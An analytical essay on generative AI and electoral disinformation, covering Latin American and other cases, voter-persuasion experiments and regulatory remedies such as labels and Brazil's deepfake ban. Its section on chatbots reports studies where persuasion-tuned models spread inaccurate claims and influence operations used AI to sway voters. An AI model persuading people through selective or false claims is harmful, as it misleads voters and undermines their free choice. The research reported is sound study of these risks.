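Martín Pablo Villar's *The Role of Generative AI in Electoral Disinformation in Latin America* covers elections in 2023 and 2024. He sorts the fakes by whether they appeared during the campaign, on election day, or after the polls closed.

What a fake can do depends on when it appears. A candidate can answer a forged video three weeks before a vote but hardly on the day itself, as the late recording in Slovakia had already suggested. Once the polls have closed, a fake cannot change votes, but it can persuade the losing side that somebody rigged the count. The DGAP's categories sort cases by what they threaten and do not record when a fake appeared.

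Villar describes manipulated videos, recordings and images meant to discredit candidates in Argentina, Venezuela, Panama and Mexico. The techniques include cloned voices, fake pictures and personalised messages. Argentina is the best documented case, and the evidence there is fairly reassuring. *Don't Panic Yet* cites reporting that the AI material the two campaigns shared was either labelled or too plainly artificial to fool almost anyone. Milei won the run-off by about eleven points, a margin that a few fakes are very unlikely to explain.

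Villar concludes that generative AI cannot yet change an election result on its own, though he sees a significant risk to trust in democratic institutions. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, which studied Brazil and Mexico, likewise describes the use of generative AI in elections as limited. Villar's conclusion is plausible but rather safe, because hardly any message changes a result on its own. Case studies can show that fakes existed and what they were for, but not how many people changed their vote because of them.

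Villar's more useful warning is that attention to technology will hide corruption, the exclusion of voters, manipulation of the courts and a lack of transparency in elections. In Venezuela's 2024 election, such problems probably did more damage than a deepfake could have. The authorities barred the opposition leader María Corina Machado from standing, and the electoral council then declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results for each polling station.

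### Why fakes rarely change votes

*Don't Panic Yet* is a review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, two of the three researchers who had called fears about AI misinformation overblown in 2023. It explains why a study like Wang's would find little movement overall. A fake has to reach people, hold their attention and persuade them, and the change has to last until they vote. Most attempts fail at one of these steps.

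Ordinary campaigning seems to have little effect on voters. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 American field experiments, in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with real but very small effects on turnout. If 754 professional advertisements do so little, one doctored video is unlikely to do much more, unless it contains a revelation that voters believe.

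AI fakes were also a small part of what people saw. The review cites a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen of which contained AI-generated content. This figure is especially valuable because it comes from private messages. In Bangladesh, deepfakes made up 1.9 per cent of fact-checked items, and in the United States the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6 per cent of its examples of election misinformation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

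Some evidence supports Villar's worry about trust. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen deepfakes found all kinds of media less credible, even after they learned that the content was fake. But Simon and Altay see little evidence of such general doubt outside the laboratory, and the South African study did not find it either. Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections, but not subtler ones.

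### Chatbots that argue

Other experiments test chatbots that argue with voters, a use of AI that requires no fake content. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 elections. Vargiu and Nai explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the model was told to stay respectful and factual and to adapt its arguments to each person's political preferences.

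On a scale from 0 to 100, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by around ten points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

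A shift of 3.9 points on a rating scale does not mean that 3.9 per cent of voters change sides. But because Lin and colleagues assigned participants to the models at random, they can say that the conversation caused the change, which Wang cannot say about the video. The setting was artificial, however. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and in a real campaign a Trump supporter can close the window after the first message. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

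The models persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, though some of the facts were wrong, and in all three countries the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on about 700 political issues with some 77,000 participants in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. More worryingly, where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. This weakens Simon and Altay's hope that chatbots would persuade best when the evidence was on their side.

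Early evidence gave more support to their point about reaching people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025) compared chatbots with human persuaders and real campaign advertisements. The chatbots could persuade as well as people when participants had to take part, but getting voters into a conversation cost so much that traditional methods were still easier to expand.

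By 2026 this obstacle looked smaller. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than carefully selected human experts who had strong incentives to win. The effects also go beyond rating scales. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes. The conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing a real petition with a name and email address.

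This evidence supports the foundation's conclusions about fakes in 2023 and 2024, but it makes the foundation's account of the danger out of date. Its studies look mainly for fabricated material, such as an altered video or a cloned voice. A chatbot that selects true facts to favour one side fabricates nothing, and a news search would not find its private conversations. Villar's personalised messages and the Indian parties' automated calls come closest, but the Indian calls are useful mainly because they are cheap and numerous, whereas the chatbots in these experiments could answer a voter's objections. Nobody has shown that such conversations decided an election, but the foundation can no longer use the small number of successful deepfakes to measure how much AI can influence voters.

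## The remedies: literacy, labels and platform rules, or bans

The foundation stated its own position on remedies most clearly at an event it held in São Paulo on AI, fake news and Brazil's 2026 elections. "In a free society, the response to disinformation cannot be less freedom," according to *Brazil 2026*, its article on the event. The foundation rejects censorship and calls for media literacy, transparency, professional journalism and accountable platforms.

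Its partners were the Fundação Dom Cabral, a business school, and the Center for Public Leadership. The panelists were Iuri Pitta, political editor at CNN Brasil, Cristina Tardáguila, who founded the fact-checking agency Agência Lupa, and Paulo Nassar, who heads the communications association Aberje. Patrícia Marins, a communications consultant, moderated. Tardáguila presented projects that use AI to check claims in real time, and Nassar spoke about how platforms change relationships of trust. The speakers agreed that AI can be part of both the problem and the solution. The panel had no judge, party politician or platform representative, and the article omits Brazil's ban on deepfakes in election campaigns.

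The principle also leaves open what "platform accountability" means. It can mean that a company must publish data, or that it pays a fine for leaving up the wrong post. A fine gives the company a reason to delete lawful speech when in doubt. The foundation's country papers differ on this point.

### Labels

The proposals come closest to agreement on disclosure. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo want Mexico to make platforms put visible labels and watermarks on all political content they identify as AI-made. Dhanuraj and colleagues distrust strict laws but would still let India's Election Commission enforce mandatory disclosure. They note that voters often don't know that the voice on an automated call is artificial. Van Damme and colleagues want South African parties to disclose their use of AI, and they want the electoral commission to require audits of the systems.

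The important difference is who does the labelling, because a party knows whether it used AI, while a platform has to guess, and detection software makes mistakes. Under the Mexican proposal, a platform could wrongly label a genuine recording as AI-generated, which would help a politician dismiss it as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Villar's proposal for Latin America avoids this risk by certifying content, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and Electoral Disinformation*. International IDEA likewise recommends systems that record where synthetic content comes from. But people can come to doubt genuine footage that lacks a certificate, as Schwieter and Gandhi had already warned.

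The EU puts the main duty to disclose deepfakes on the people who make them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required professional users of AI to disclose that any deepfake they make is artificial. Satire and art need only a notice that does not spoil the work. The duty covers only content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so it may not cover a picture like Norbert Kleinwächter's of angry migrants. The DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms can take to reduce risks to elections.

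Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Labeling therefore slightly reduces the credibility of a party that honestly labels a harmless video, but not that of an anonymous faker who leaves the label off.

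Labels can also change how people see unlabelled material. For *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed more than 5,000 people news headlines and attached fact-checkers' warnings to some of the false ones. People who saw these warnings judged the headlines without them to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The study tested warnings about falsehood rather than AI labels, but voters could easily draw a similar inference from AI labels. If they get used to seeing AI material labelled, an unlabelled fake may look more like a real recording.

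Labels do even less to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) report a similar result for video in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, they showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other misdeed. Many still relied on the confession after a warning, even when they accepted that the video was fake.

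Disclosure is still worth requiring because it lets journalists and voters hold a party responsible for what it makes, but it does much less to protect the person in the video.

### Platform rules

Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo want platforms to publish reports on how they rank, recommend or suppress election content and how they look for deepfakes, with regular outside audits. They also suggest a Mexican version of the EU's trusted flaggers, which are bodies that a national regulator approves to report illegal content. Under the DSA, platforms must handle these bodies' reports first but still decide what to remove. In Mexico, the electoral institute, INE, would choose fact-checkers, trade unions and digital rights groups as flaggers.

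Trusted flaggers report only what is already illegal, so they create no new ban. But the Mexican paper also calls for sanctions on anyone who uses generative AI "to manipulate electoral outcomes", and it doesn't define manipulation, even though all campaigning is meant to change the outcome. A hostile prosecutor could apply such a rule to an unflattering parody, and trusted flaggers would then have a duty to report it. The paper also recommends AI systems that scan platforms and political forums for gendered abuse and alert moderators or the police. The aim is good, but automated monitoring of political speech on behalf of the police is hard to reconcile with the foundation's principle.

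Dhanuraj and colleagues warn that this kind of law endangers free expression by making platforms liable. They point to India's draft Broadcast Bill of 2023, which the government withdrew after severe criticism of its vague rules. Compliance also costs money, and an independent candidate without a party's lawyers to fill in forms and contest removals may stop using the tools that made campaigning affordable.

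The papers' own evidence shows why others want firmer rules. As a test, campaigners including the corporate accountability group Ekō submitted AI-manipulated advertisements to Meta that contained anti-Muslim remarks and false claims about political leaders, and Meta approved them. The company replied that it does not fact-check politicians because it is committed to free expression. The Indian paper proposes instead that a committee of political parties, platforms and law enforcement agencies monitor online content. This committee might not protect small parties well, because their established rivals would sit on it.

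To counter foreign interference, Wang wants platforms to disclose manipulation campaigns proactively instead of deleting reported content at once. Deletion removes the evidence, so the public never learns what happened and researchers cannot study it. He also wants more data about accounts, modeled on the EU's policies on advertising databases and on showing where a page's administrators are. He acknowledges that authoritarian governments could use such data to find activists.

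Taiwan's experience helps to explain his preference. The Thomson Foundation's *AI disinformation attacks Taiwan* describes amendments of June 2023 that punish election deepfakes with up to seven years in prison. The fake confession of Lai Ching-te still spread seven months later. The law may deter people in Taiwan, but it is unlikely to deter an operator in mainland China. Wang's remedy, however, can be too slow. If a platform leaves a smear up and explains it to voters only after the election, the explanation comes too late to inform their votes. A platform could instead stop recommending the video immediately, attach a notice and keep a copy for researchers.

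The EU's rules on political advertising show that even pure transparency has drawbacks. Since 10 October 2025, every political advertisement has had to carry a label that names the sponsor, the election concerned and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Online advertisements must also go into a public archive. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertisements in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta found the rules unworkable and stopped carrying political advertising in the EU. Although the rules did not ban political advertising, parties lost one of the cheapest ways to reach strangers. This supports the Indian authors' concern about small parties, since a party that already has a large following needs paid reach less than a newcomer does.

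### Media literacy

Nobody in the foundation's series objects to media literacy. Villar wants campaigns for the public. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo would add courses for first-time voters, the elderly and minorities, and Van Damme and colleagues want training in underserved communities. Media literacy appeals to liberals because it leaves the judgement to the citizen. The evidence suggests that it can work, but brief training has had mixed results.

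In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5 per cent in the United States and by 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians, but had no effect in a largely rural sample in northern India. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), Sumitra Badrinathan tested an hour of in-home training in a study of 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar around the 2019 election. On average, the training did not make people better at identifying misinformation.

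A much longer course did better in the same state. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues tested a four-month classroom programme in a field experiment with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. Pupils offered the course became significantly better at telling true from false information, and the gain was still there four months later. The lessons dealt with health, but the pupils also got better at recognising political misinformation, and their parents got better at telling true from false information. This is strong evidence for sustained teaching in schools, but it doesn't justify a poster campaign three weeks before an election, which is much cheaper and therefore more likely to happen.

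Literacy lessons are likely to stay useful for longer if they teach people to check who published a clip than if they teach them to look for visual flaws. Dhanuraj and colleagues describe checking a suspect video by eye for unnatural expressions, lip movements and lighting. This advice soon becomes outdated, and a voter who has learned it may trust a good fake more because it passes the test. Overconfidence is already common. In the Ipsos survey that Van Damme and colleagues use, 75 per cent of South Africans were confident that they could tell real news from fake, but only 49 per cent thought the average person could.

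Media literacy courses can also teach too much doubt. Trust in the news in Mexico fell from 49 per cent in 2017 to 35 per cent in 2024, and a course that makes people suspicious of everything would lower it further. This is one reason to pair literacy with support for good journalism, as the foundation does. Wang expects a flood of fakes to send people back to established media, but the Mexican figures show little sign of this.

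### Brazil's ban

Brazil has gone much further. Its Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, judges election disputes and writes the detailed rules for campaigns. For the 2024 local elections, according to slides from a regional electoral court, TRE-MT, the TSE banned deepfakes, required a notice on AI-made propaganda, limited chatbots that pose as real people, and made platforms that break the rules liable.

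*Desinformação e uso de IA nas Eleições 2026*, a guide from the federal prosecutors (MPF), explains the current rules. Campaigns must label AI material as "synthetic content". They may not use fabricated content to spread claims that are false or taken out of context and could damage the election. They also may not create or alter the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, to harm or favour a candidacy, even with the person's permission.

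Brazil's ban covers much more than deception. Two of the best-known Indian uses, the recreations of dead leaders in Tamil Nadu and the labelled messages in Arvind Kejriwal's voice, would probably be illegal in a Brazilian campaign. The ban also overlaps awkwardly with the labelling rule, since nearly everything in a campaign is meant to harm or favour somebody.

The TSE tightened the rules in March 2026 with *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content showing a candidate or public figure in the days around the vote, according to O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026). This closes the gap that the late recording in Slovakia exposed. Another new rule forbids paying people to post political content on their own accounts. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) notes that several civil society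 organisations had proposed this ban, and that people can still post spontaneously.

Enforcement began before the 2026 campaign. In May, the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by the candidate Evandro Leitão in a case from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza. It treated the deepfake ban as "objective" and held that a fine could apply, which suggests that a breach is enough, without proof that the fake did damage. Lawyers had argued about this since 2024. IDP's *Construindo Consensos*, a technical note from a Brazilian law school, lists as open questions whether potential harm is required and whether a deepfake in a private messaging group must go viral before the court can act.

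The hardest case of 2026 concerned a video in which a digital copy of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son Flávio for president. Bolsonaro's party showed it at the convention that nominated Flávio. The federation that includes President Lula's Workers' Party asked the court for urgent action against the video. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports that the judges refused on 1 September by four votes to three. They ruled that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording. They also limited the ban to electoral propaganda, by five votes to two, and held, by four to three, that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into illegal early campaigning.

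The realism test is a sensible improvement because it leaves room for cartoons and obvious satire. The rest of the ruling is harder to defend as protection for voters, since a realistic imitation of a famous politician can mislead people just as well on a convention stage as in an advertisement. According to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), the decision could affect more than 50 election cases, some over videos that simulated political support or presented non-existent polls. The court settled what the ban meant about a month before the first round on 4 October, more than two weeks into the campaign.

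By mid-September the TSE had taken down more than 40 items in the dispute between the Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro campaigns, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Brazilian press reports. The grounds included misuse of AI, disinformation, unproven accusations of crimes, and breaches of other campaign rules. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many deepfakes the court stopped, but it shows how readily the court removes other kinds of speech.

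### Restriction and the liberal reply

Supporters of the ban first point to the lack of time. Coutinho (2026), in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, reports that the TSE judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques defends preventive measures against deepfakes. In the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), a judge argues that the court can adapt rules to new technology faster than a legislature, and that politicians who abuse AI should lose their seats. A country can't easily rerun an election, and media literacy takes years to build. Clark and Lewandowsky found that labels don't reliably cancel the effect of what people have seen.

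A ban on realistic impersonation also restricts freedom less than it may seem to. Anybody who thinks that Lai has an illegitimate child could still say so, and be held responsible for the claim, but could not make Lai appear to confess. Most legal systems already treat a forged signature differently from an insulting opinion, and a forged voice is arguably closer to the signature.

The argument for a ban is strongest for sexual deepfakes, which harm the victim even if they don't change any votes, and which few liberals would defend as political speech. Mexico's Ley Olimpia punishes distributing intimate images without consent with three to six years in prison. Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo say the law also covers AI-manipulated images, though nobody had applied it to such images when they wrote.

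Liberals reply that real bans don't stay this narrow. In Brazil, the judge quoted in the TSE bulletin defends a total ban on using bots to promote content, even when the content is true. In Mexico, an electoral tribunal fined the opposition party PAN over an AI-made image of a child in an advertisement. The party said the child did not exist, but the tribunal could not check this, so it gave priority to child protection.

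The Brazilian vote also raises a worry about who decides such cases. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed two of the four judges in the majority to the Supreme Court, though Lula had appointed a third. There is no evidence that any of them voted out of loyalty. But when one vote determines whether a presidential campaign may use a video, the losing side will suspect that loyalty played a part, and the ban can damage the trust it is meant to protect.

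A broad ban would also restrict a great deal of harmless campaigning for a small gain, because researchers have found few fakes that moved many votes. That objection is much weaker against a narrow rule on realistic fakes that make a real person appear to say something they didn't, without consent or disclosure. The foundation doesn't want authorities to "decide what is true", which a court has to do when it removes misleading claims. A court would have less to decide if it asked only whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording, and evidence can usually settle that.
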